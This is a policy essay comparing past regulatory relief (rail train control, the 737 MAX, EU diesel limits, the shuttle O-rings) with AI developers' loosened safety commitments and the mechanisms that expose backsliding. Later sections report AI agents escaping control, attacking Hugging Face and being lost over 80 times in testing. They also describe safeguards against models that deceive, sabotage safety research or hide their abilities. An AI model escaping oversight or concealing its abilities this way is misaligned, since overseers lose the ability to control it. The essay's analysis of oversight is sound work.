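| September 2020 | All but about 223 | Over 99% |
| December 29, 2020 | All 57,536 | 100% |

Batory (2019), in *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation*, told the Senate that four railroads had met the 2018 deadline and that his agency had approved all 37 other railroads' requests for a second extension. Thirteen of the 37 had qualified under substitute criteria, often by reaching an earlier stage of testing. Several blamed suppliers, since only about ten major firms supplied the whole industry. Even so, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the technology was in operation on every required mile.

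The U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) said that railroads had achieved more in 2017 and 2018 than in the previous eight years combined. That overstates how much progress sped up, because a mile counts only once the system is working, and railroads had spent years installing equipment before they could switch it on. The number of railroads that the department considered at risk of missing the deadline fell from 18 to zero over those two years, which is better evidence that the conditions helped.

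The delay also led to deaths. Sumwalt (2018), in *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, counted 22 accidents, with 29 deaths, that train control could have prevented since the 2008 law. More than half of those killed died before the original deadline, so the extension did not cause their deaths. But after it, three people died in DuPont, Washington, in December 2017 and two in Cayce, South Carolina, in February 2018. Another three died when freight trains collided near Panhandle, Texas, in June 2016, according to Engineering Ethics Blog's *Some Answers About the Panhandle Cornfield Meet of 2016* (2018). NPR's *Positive Train Control Might Have Prevented Fatal Crash In June* (2016) confirms that this track had no train control.

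The railroads could not have met the original deadline, so enforcing it would have prevented these eight deaths only by stopping the trains. Some passengers would have driven instead, which is more dangerous per mile. Workers had switched off the signals when the Cayce crash happened, partly to prepare for train control, so a rushed installation might have caused more accidents like it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

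Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor misreported the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Flight-control software then repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots faced a confusing set of alarms. A 2020 law required any airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified after December 27, 2022, to have a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings for pilots by importance.

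Two new versions of the 737, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were not going to be certified by the deadline. Boeing had more than 1,000 orders for them but reportedly threatened to cancel both if the deadline was not extended, according to American Machinist's *Federal Spending Bill Extends 737 MAX Deadline* (2022). Boeing also argued that pilots who switch between versions of the 737 are safer if the cockpits match. Claims Journal (2022) reported that some aviation unions warned of job losses, while families of the crash victims opposed any relief.

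In December 2022, Congress removed the deadline for these aircraft. In return, it required two improvements to every MAX, including those already in service. One gives the flight computer a third, calculated reading of the wing's angle, so that a single bad sensor is easier to detect. The other lets pilots shut off false stall and overspeed alarms. The Columbian's *Congress clears FAA to certify Boeing 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 unchanged* points out that the MAX 10 still won't meet the latest alerting standard. As with the rewritten Clean Air Act, Congress weakened the requirement but applied it more widely, since the 2020 rule would not have covered the older planes.

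Under the new requirement, nobody may operate a MAX without the improvements once three years have passed since the FAA certified the MAX 10, according to the clause that AirInsight quotes. Because the deadline depends on certification, every delay at Boeing also delayed the safety work. In 2022, Boeing expected certification in late 2023 at the earliest, which would have put the fleet's deadline in late 2026. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on October 20, 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that newly certificated planes must therefore have the improvements from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029. Boeing probably did not stall on purpose, since it had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 and could not deliver any of them before certification.

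The FAA also kept its power to refuse certification. Before it approved the MAX 7 in August 2026, it required changes to the flight-control software, the alerting system and the engine anti-ice system, according to Reuters' *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* (2026). But the exemption from the original alerting rule is permanent. Boeing can keep building both versions without a fully modern system, and airlines may fly them for decades.

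### Diesel cars in the European Union

Since 2014, the European Union has limited new diesel car models to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Many met this limit in the laboratory but emitted several times as much on the road. In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise the laboratory test and run more cleanly during it.

The EU added a road test in which the car carries portable measuring equipment, but let cars exceed the limit in this test by a multiple called the conformity factor. The member states raised the values that the European Commission had proposed for this factor.

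| New models from | Conformity factor | Nitrogen oxides allowed on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 (originally 1.5) | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The Commission justified the later factors by the inaccuracy of portable equipment. Such inaccuracy justifies some allowance, but this one always favoured the carmaker, since a car that truly emitted 110 milligrams would usually pass in 2020. The first factor, 2.1, went well beyond measurement error and was openly meant to give companies time to redesign their cars. It was still an improvement on actual practice, because no road test had existed before.

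In February 2016, the European Parliament narrowly voted against blocking the factors. Paris, Brussels and Madrid then sued, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to loosen a limit that Parliament and the member states had set in law. The court left the factors in place temporarily so that the EU could replace them. In January 2022, the higher Court of Justice overturned this judgment because the cities had no right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the factors were lawful.

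The factors therefore survived in court, but the excess they permitted fell from 88 milligrams to 8 between 2017 and 2023. Better instruments made a smaller allowance possible, and carmakers improved their exhaust treatment so much that many new diesels emitted less than 80 milligrams on the road. The relief was mostly temporary, though the dirtier cars that companies sold in the meantime will be in use for years.

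### The space shuttle's O-rings

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. NASA required the second ring to seal the joint if the first failed. By late 1982 it had accepted that the joint flexed at ignition and the second ring might not seal. It waived the requirement in March 1983 and kept flying the shuttle.

On several later flights, gas damaged the rings. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through a first ring and eroded its backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a launch constraint in response, a formal bar on flying until NASA had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the senior officials responsible for launches did not know about the constraint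 or the waivers.

Challenger launched on January 28, 1986, after a freezing night. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned that cold would stiffen the rings, but its managers overruled them. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see something the design does not allow, such as a scorched O-ring. They analyse it, judge the risk acceptable and fly again. When the shuttle returns safely, they take the flight as confirmation of their judgment and come to see scorching as normal. They then compare the next, slightly worse case with the last one instead of the original design.

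Vaughan argued that NASA's managers mostly followed the agency's own procedures and did not think they were gambling with lives. If she is right, looking for people who knowingly break rules would not catch the problem. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, gave an example of the managers' reasoning. After gas eroded a ring by a third of its radius, NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three because the ring would fail only if the erosion went three times as deep. Feynman objected that the ring was not designed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong.

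The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If each flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely (0.96 to the 24th power). NASA could not tell from such a record whether the shuttle was fairly safe or very dangerous, and the record was even weaker evidence about a launch colder than any before it.

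### What the relief that ended had in common

| | Train control | 737 MAX | Diesel cars | O-rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the relief have an expiry date? | Yes, with a final limit of 2020 | No for the alerting rule, yes for the substitute | Yes for the first factor, not for the second | No |
| Were there milestones? | Yes, and the public could see them | One date for new planes and one for the fleet | Two scheduled steps, then yearly reviews | None that had to be met before the next flight |
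| What was the penalty for missing them? | Fines | Planes may not fly | No approval for the model | None |
| Could an outside body refuse renewal? | Yes, if a railroad failed the criteria | Congress would have to change the law | Parliament could object, but the cities' lawsuit failed | No |
| What happened? | Full compliance, five years late | Original rule abandoned, substitute due by 2029 | Relief nearly gone | Seven deaths |

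An outside body's power to refuse extensions may matter even if the body never uses it. The railroad regulator approved every extension request, but a company that had installed nothing by the end of 2018 would not have met the criteria for one. Mulloy, by contrast, could waive his own constraint at each launch without proving that anyone was closer to fixing the joint.

An expiry date achieves little if it can easily be extended. The president can renew the two-year exemptions from American air-pollution rules, whereas the railroads would have needed a new act of Congress to go beyond 2020. The penalty for missing a deadline must also be credible. The railroads' original deadline failed partly because enforcing it would have meant stopping trains across the country, while fining one railroad for missing its own installation target affected nobody else.

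We cannot prove from these four cases that the features caused the outcomes. The cases are all famous, and Challenger is famous because it ended badly. NASA must have waived many other requirements without losing a shuttle, but few people have written about those waivers. Only train control had all four features in full, so we cannot tell which of them mattered.

Feasibility may also explain much of the difference. Railroads and carmakers were installing or improving technology that already worked somewhere, and legislators may be more willing to set a firm final date when they expect companies to meet it. Conditions can keep a company from wasting an extension, but they cannot guarantee that a solution exists. The EPA's annual waivers for cellulosic biofuel had dates, forecasts and frequent court review, but the agency kept issuing them because hardly anyone could make the fuel.

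### Which pattern AI relief follows

California and New York removed their bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models without setting a date to restore them, and imposed lesser duties that they can enforce, much as Congress did with the alerting rule for the MAX. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI is closer to the railroads' extension because it has fixed dates, but it does not require companies to report their progress toward compliance.

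The relief Anthropic gave itself in February 2026 looks more like NASA's, because it has no binding end date and the same organisation sets the standard and decides whether to proceed without meeting it. But Anthropic publishes its reasoning, whereas Mulloy's superiors did not know about his waivers. Anthropic also decided in November to delay training until its alignment and security improved, which is the kind of decision NASA failed to make about the O-rings.

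If Anthropic resumes after that delay in January 2027 and shows which improvements met the standard it had set, or extends the delay because the improvements fell short, it is still using the standard to make decisions. If it resumes on schedule with the same weaknesses and a new explanation of why they are tolerable, it will have done what NASA did. The outside evaluators it has promised to host could help the public tell which has happened.

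Anthropic's future Risk Reports may show whether departures from safety standards are becoming normal. A company could reasonably cite new tests or stronger safeguards as evidence that a model is safe, but it would be repeating NASA's mistake if it relied mainly on having released similar models without a disaster.

The EU's first test comes on December 2, 2027, when the first postponed duties are due to start. A second postponement would not by itself prove that the EU had abandoned them, since the railroads also received two. A second postponement would be more worrying if the EU again asked companies for nothing in return, or if the technical standards were still missing and nobody could say what remained to be done. In the United States, a law letting officials block unsafe models would give someone outside the companies the power to refuse, which is missing from the relief AI developers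 now receive. Officials would show that this power was real by blocking a model, as would a company that changed its plans to avoid being blocked.

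## What slows the lowering of standards or exposes it

The railroads' final deadline held partly because only Congress could move it. Legislators have tried several other ways to make a standard harder to lower. Companies and campaigners more often rely on publicity, which makes somebody more likely to notice and object when a standard is lowered but doesn't make it harder to lower.

### Rules against going backwards

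An anti-backsliding rule legally bars replacing a standard with a weaker one. US appliance law has had one since 1987. The Department of Energy may raise the minimum efficiency required of refrigerators and air conditioners but not lower it.

In its last days, the Clinton administration finished a standard that required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration tried to lower the requirement to 20%. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the bar on weakening standards had applied from the day the department published the stricter one, which then took effect in 2006. Because the bar applied only from publication, an administration could avoid it by leaving a finished standard unpublished. The department completed four more standards in December 2016 but did not publish them under the next administration. Another appeals court ordered it to do so in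 2019.

In May 2025, the Department of Energy proposed 47 deregulatory actions, many of which would rescind or weaken efficiency and water-use standards. For some products, it proposed to withdraw its earlier decision that the law covers them, so the law's bar on weakening standards would no longer apply. Environmental groups objected that the law forbids such rollbacks. The EPA's request that a court strike down some of its PFAS limits was another way around such a bar.

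Congress added a more flexible bar to the Clean Water Act in 1987. When a factory renews its permit to discharge wastewater, the new limits generally may not be looser than the old ones. The regulator may relax a limit, though, if it made a technical mistake or if new information would have justified a looser limit from the start. A change of policy is not enough, because new regulations and guidance do not count as new information.

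Another exception applies when a factory has installed the required equipment and run it properly but still misses its limit. The regulator may then relax the limit to the level the factory actually achieved, as long as it is no weaker than the national minimum for that industry. Under a similar rule, an AI company could qualify for relief if it had bought and operated the equipment for RAND's SL4 and still failed tests by skilled attackers, but not if it had only estimated the cost.

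No AI law described so far contains such a bar. Anthropic's policy comes closest. In it, the company promises to keep its ASL-3 protections. Williams and Freund note that it also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. But Anthropic can revise both promises.

### Automatic penalties for a regulator's delay

An anti-backsliding rule does nothing if a regulator never issues the standard. Congress, which distrusted the EPA after Anne Gorsuch ran it, addressed this in a 1984 law on hazardous waste. The law required the EPA to set treatment standards for hundreds of wastes in stages. It also included what lawyers call a hammer, a provision that barred companies from putting the remaining untreated wastes in landfills if the EPA missed the final deadline of May 8, 1990.

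The hammer gave industry a reason to press for a workable rule. A chemical company would normally welcome a regulator's delay, but now delay could leave it with waste it had nowhere to put. The EPA issued the last large set of standards on the final day. For some earlier stages, Congress had chosen a milder penalty that still allowed landfilling under certain conditions, and the EPA left many of those wastes without standards until the full ban was close.

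An agency can meet its deadline with a bad rule. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the 1990 rule because they let companies dilute some wastes without dealing adequately with the toxic chemicals in them. An agency can also deny that the penalty for missing a deadline applies. Under a 2007 law, the least efficient light bulbs would become illegal to sell in 2020 if the Department of Energy did not finish a rule on light bulbs by 2017. The department missed that deadline, then declared in 2019 that the ban had not taken effect. A new administration reversed that decision in 2022.

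The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI when the technical standards were late. A hammer would instead have barred companies from selling high-risk systems until the standards were ready, giving companies with experts on the standards bodies a strong reason to hurry the work. But a hammer needs a ban that the government is willing to enforce, and it might be willing to enforce one on new frontier models.

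### Waivers and the people who grant them

The 1984 waste law also set strict conditions for a waiver. A company that could not treat its waste in time had to show the EPA a binding contract to build or obtain the capacity, and prove that circumstances beyond its control had caused the delay. The EPA could then grant a one-year extension, renewable once. A signed contract is harder to fake than a plan. The presidential exemptions from air-pollution limits in 2025 required far less of applicants.

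AI developers release stronger models several times a year, so a one-year waiver could cover several of them. A waiver tied to a single model would require the developer to justify a new waiver for the next one. That requirement would still achieve little if the authority approved every application or could not check the developer's claims.

It also matters whether the people who decide would profit from saying yes. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no such interest, since they hold no shares in the company. Version 3.2 of the policy lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly, which is useful because the Trust cannot question decisions it doesn't know about.

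These powers concern who checks the company's reasoning. Unless Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the policy gives the Trust no power to hold back a model, even after a damning outside review. The Trust would have to use its influence over the board. Because that is a drastic step, the Trust is better placed to stop a serious abuse than a series of small reductions in safety standards.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which controls the company, is less separate from it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical tracker, grades OpenAI's compliance with its October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The agreement required a second foundation director who is not on the company's board, and OpenAI appointed one about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, so mostly the same people would judge whether the company should give up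 revenue for safety.

### Publishing every change

The simplest way to expose softening is to publish each new version of a standard with its deletions and additions marked. This works best on small changes. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed its insider standard by editing a footnote, a change few readers would have found by comparing two long documents.

Marked-up copies work worst for large changes. By late May 2026, Anthropic's list of policy versions offered marked-up copies of 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not of 3.0, which had removed the pause commitment. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text, so readers would need a table of old and new duties instead. Williams and Freund had to do much of that comparison themselves.

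California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a change weeks after it happens, possibly after the developer has released a model that the old version would have blocked. The law also doesn't say what counts as a good justification, so a developer could comply by writing that its competitors do less, if that were the true reason.

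A developer can also choose which document the law covers. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. If California can enforce only that document, then dropping the pause from the better-known policy reduced the state's power less than it first appears. OpenAI also has two documents and is already in a dispute about them.

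### Whether a self-written framework can bind

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

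The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework and therefore California's new AI safety law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

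OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It said the safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think the model had this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment.

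The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had defended SB 1047, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI applied two different standards of proof. It assumed that the model might be dangerous at hacking because it could not rule this out. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it assumed that the model did not have the ability because indirect tests had not detected it. The second assumption meant that OpenAI did not have to apply the extra safeguards. This does not prove a breach, since the disputed sentence may have meant what OpenAI says. But a marked-up copy of the framework would not have shown the change, because OpenAI changed only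 its stated interpretation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can enforce SB 53, but his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Later coverage does not mention any ruling on the dispute by a court or regulator.

The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and pointed to its assessments under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework does not assess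 loss of control.

An official could settle this complaint more easily, because anyone can check whether a published safety report contains a tier, while judging a model's autonomy takes expertise and access. A self-written framework can therefore bind a company on the points it states plainly, if somebody is willing to enforce them, but the law gives companies a reason to write fewer such points. The penalty is also small, since SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a hundredth of what SB 1047 could have imposed for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train.

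Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, finds a breach of California's SB 53 "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own rules and change them. OpenAI once opposed the law, but in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Laws against misleading the public and investors

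Older laws can apply to safety promises that SB 53 does not cover. On November 16, 2026, Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped, while telling the public that it ran its tests under strict control. It adds that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

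The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and nuisance. Courts can use unfair-competition law to punish a company for misleading claims about safety. Nuisance law can go further, because a court may order someone to remove a danger to the public even if they never promised to. A nuisance claim is therefore closer to an outcome standard than anything in SB 53, though a judge would have to decide what level of danger is unacceptable.

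The case also illustrates how a company can frustrate an investigation. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The state can, however, ask a judge to compel answers, which a journalist or a nonprofit usually cannot do.

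Florida has sued under its unfair trade practices law, alleging that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of a wider investigation by the Federal Trade Commission.

Securities law gives companies another reason to be honest, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important. This may be why Anthropic admitted in its share-sale documents that it had once noticed an acceleration only afterwards, as it had no obvious commercial reason to disclose this. Investors did not immediately punish the company for delaying training. Its shares, which now trade publicly, rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), though one morning's trading proves little.

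Laws of this kind punish deception, so they do not stop a company from openly lowering a standard. They may even encourage vague promises, because a court can test "we will pause" more easily than "we will strive to be careful". Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz quotes this proposal and strongly supports it.

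### Staff who can report

Employees often know about a broken rule long before outsiders do. SB 53 protects staff whose work concerns catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other engineers may notice the same problem without this protection.

Anthropic already had an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy. In February 2026 it updated its rules on reporting and retaliation and published them in March. The new rules add channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route may prove more useful, because an employee who is unsure whether a delayed test breaks the policy may not want to make a formal accusation.

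Staff can only report breaches of rules that still exist. In the same month that Anthropic internally released an update giving staff better ways to report breaches, it turned many of its firm commitments into recommendations, which left fewer duties to breach. Disclosing lapses can even lead a developer to soften its rules. In 2024, after reviewing its own lapses, Anthropic concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance but also a more flexible policy.

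### Outside evaluators and trackers

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models.

METR published its first assessment under this kind of access on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its conclusions depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.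 Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and where the gaps are, but cannot check most of the reasoning.

A month before the team started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them.

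METR has said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold earlier than Anthropic admitted, which counts against the charge that METR is too close to the company to disagree with it. The objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic could end METR's access, though it would have to explain why. The law on evaluators that Amodei wants would remove that weakness if it also specified who chooses and pays them.

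Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture will find it harder than METR to appear independent, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

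Trackers such as the Midas Project need no permission from the company, so the company cannot dismiss them. They compare its promises with its public documents, which is how the Midas Project noticed the missing risk tiers. But they cannot see a breach that leaves no public trace, and they are vulnerable to legal costs, since even a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to respond to a subpoena. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed the Midas Project and Encode, the group Calvin works for, seeking private communications about SB 53 and information about funders. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve evidence for its case against Elon Musk, but the groups called the subpoenas intimidation.

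### Do ratchets lock in mistakes?

A rule that can only get stricter may trap people with a bad standard, so lawmakers who foresee this may start with a weak one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that companies can meet a strict rule. The rule would bring $100 million a year in benefits if they can and cost $300 million a year if they can't. It could last ten years, but after one year everyone will know whether they can. Suppose also that without a bar on weakening the rule, political pressure has an even chance of ending it after the first year, even if companies can meet it.

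| Arrangement | Total if companies can meet it | Total if they cannot | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bar on weakening the rule | $550 million on average | –$300 million | $295 million |
| A bar without exceptions | $1,000 million | –$3,000 million | –$200 million |
| A bar that allows proven mistakes to be corrected | $1,000 million | –$300 million | $610 million |

A sensible legislator would reject the strict rule if it came with an absolute ban on weakening it later, even though the rule would probably succeed. If the ban has an exception for proven mistakes, the rule is worth more than it would be with no ban. The Clean Water Act comes close to a ban with this exception, while the appliance law is closer to an absolute ban. In 2016 the Department of Energy began posting finished standards for 45 days before publication so that people could find errors while the department could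 still correct them.

The example assumes that someone can honestly tell whether a standard is mistaken or merely inconvenient. For standards on protecting model weights, tests by skilled attackers could supply much of the evidence. For alignment, nobody could yet prove a standard either right or mistaken, so the decision would depend on who had the burden of proof. A cautious legislature would require the developer to prove that the standard was mistaken.

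### Does disclosure matter if nobody can act on it?

The strongest evidence for this worry is that some disclosures have had little effect. METR publicly disputed Anthropic's judgment about its research threshold, but the policy imposed only modest duties for crossing it, so who was right made little difference. The accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex has led to no known penalty.

After the Hugging Face attack became public, however, California opened an investigation, served a subpoena and sued, while OpenAI asked for a stricter law. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also says the department is monitoring whether the wider AI industry complies with state law. But this attack had a victim, and an official had the legal power to act. A company that quietly raises a capability threshold harms nobody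 immediately, so disclosure of the change may reach no one with both a reason and the power to respond.

Disclosure therefore works best when it has automatic consequences. For example, if an embedded evaluator reports a serious breach, a law could bar the developer from releasing the model until a regulator has reviewed it. Without such a rule, the effect of disclosure depends on whether customers, investors, employees or voters care enough to penalize the company.

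### Which changes each device can catch

The table compares the devices with ways of softening a standard, such as redefining the harm, raising a threshold or no longer enforcing the rule.

| Device | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-backsliding rule | A higher risk threshold, a new "feasible" clause, a result replaced by a process | Failure to enforce, removal of a product from the law, repeal by the legislature |
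| Automatic penalty for delay | Postponement by the regulator | A weak rule issued on time, a claim that the penalty does not apply |
| Expiring waiver with proof from the applicant | Open-ended exemptions and postponements | Routine renewal by a lenient authority |
| Approval by a body that does not profit | Any change the body has power to refuse, such as Anthropic's reliance on marginal risk | Changes outside its powers, facts the company does not tell it |
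| Marked-up versions | Any small change of wording | New interpretations, failure to enforce, complete rewrites |
| SB 53's duty to publish changes | Material changes to the framework that the law covers | Changes to other policies, new interpretations, a framework that was weak from the start |
| Reports on the gap between safeguards and the goal | A shift to marginal risk, a process that leaves the result unsafe | A lowered goal, a gap the company misjudges |
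| Protected channels for staff | Failure to enforce, secret exemptions | Changes the company is entitled to make |
| Embedded evaluators | Failure to enforce, generous readings of a threshold | Evidence the company withholds or redacts, any breach after their access ends |
| Independent trackers | Missed public promises, new interpretations | Anything that leaves no public trace |
| Consumer-protection and securities law | False or misleading claims about any of these changes | Softening that the company openly admits |
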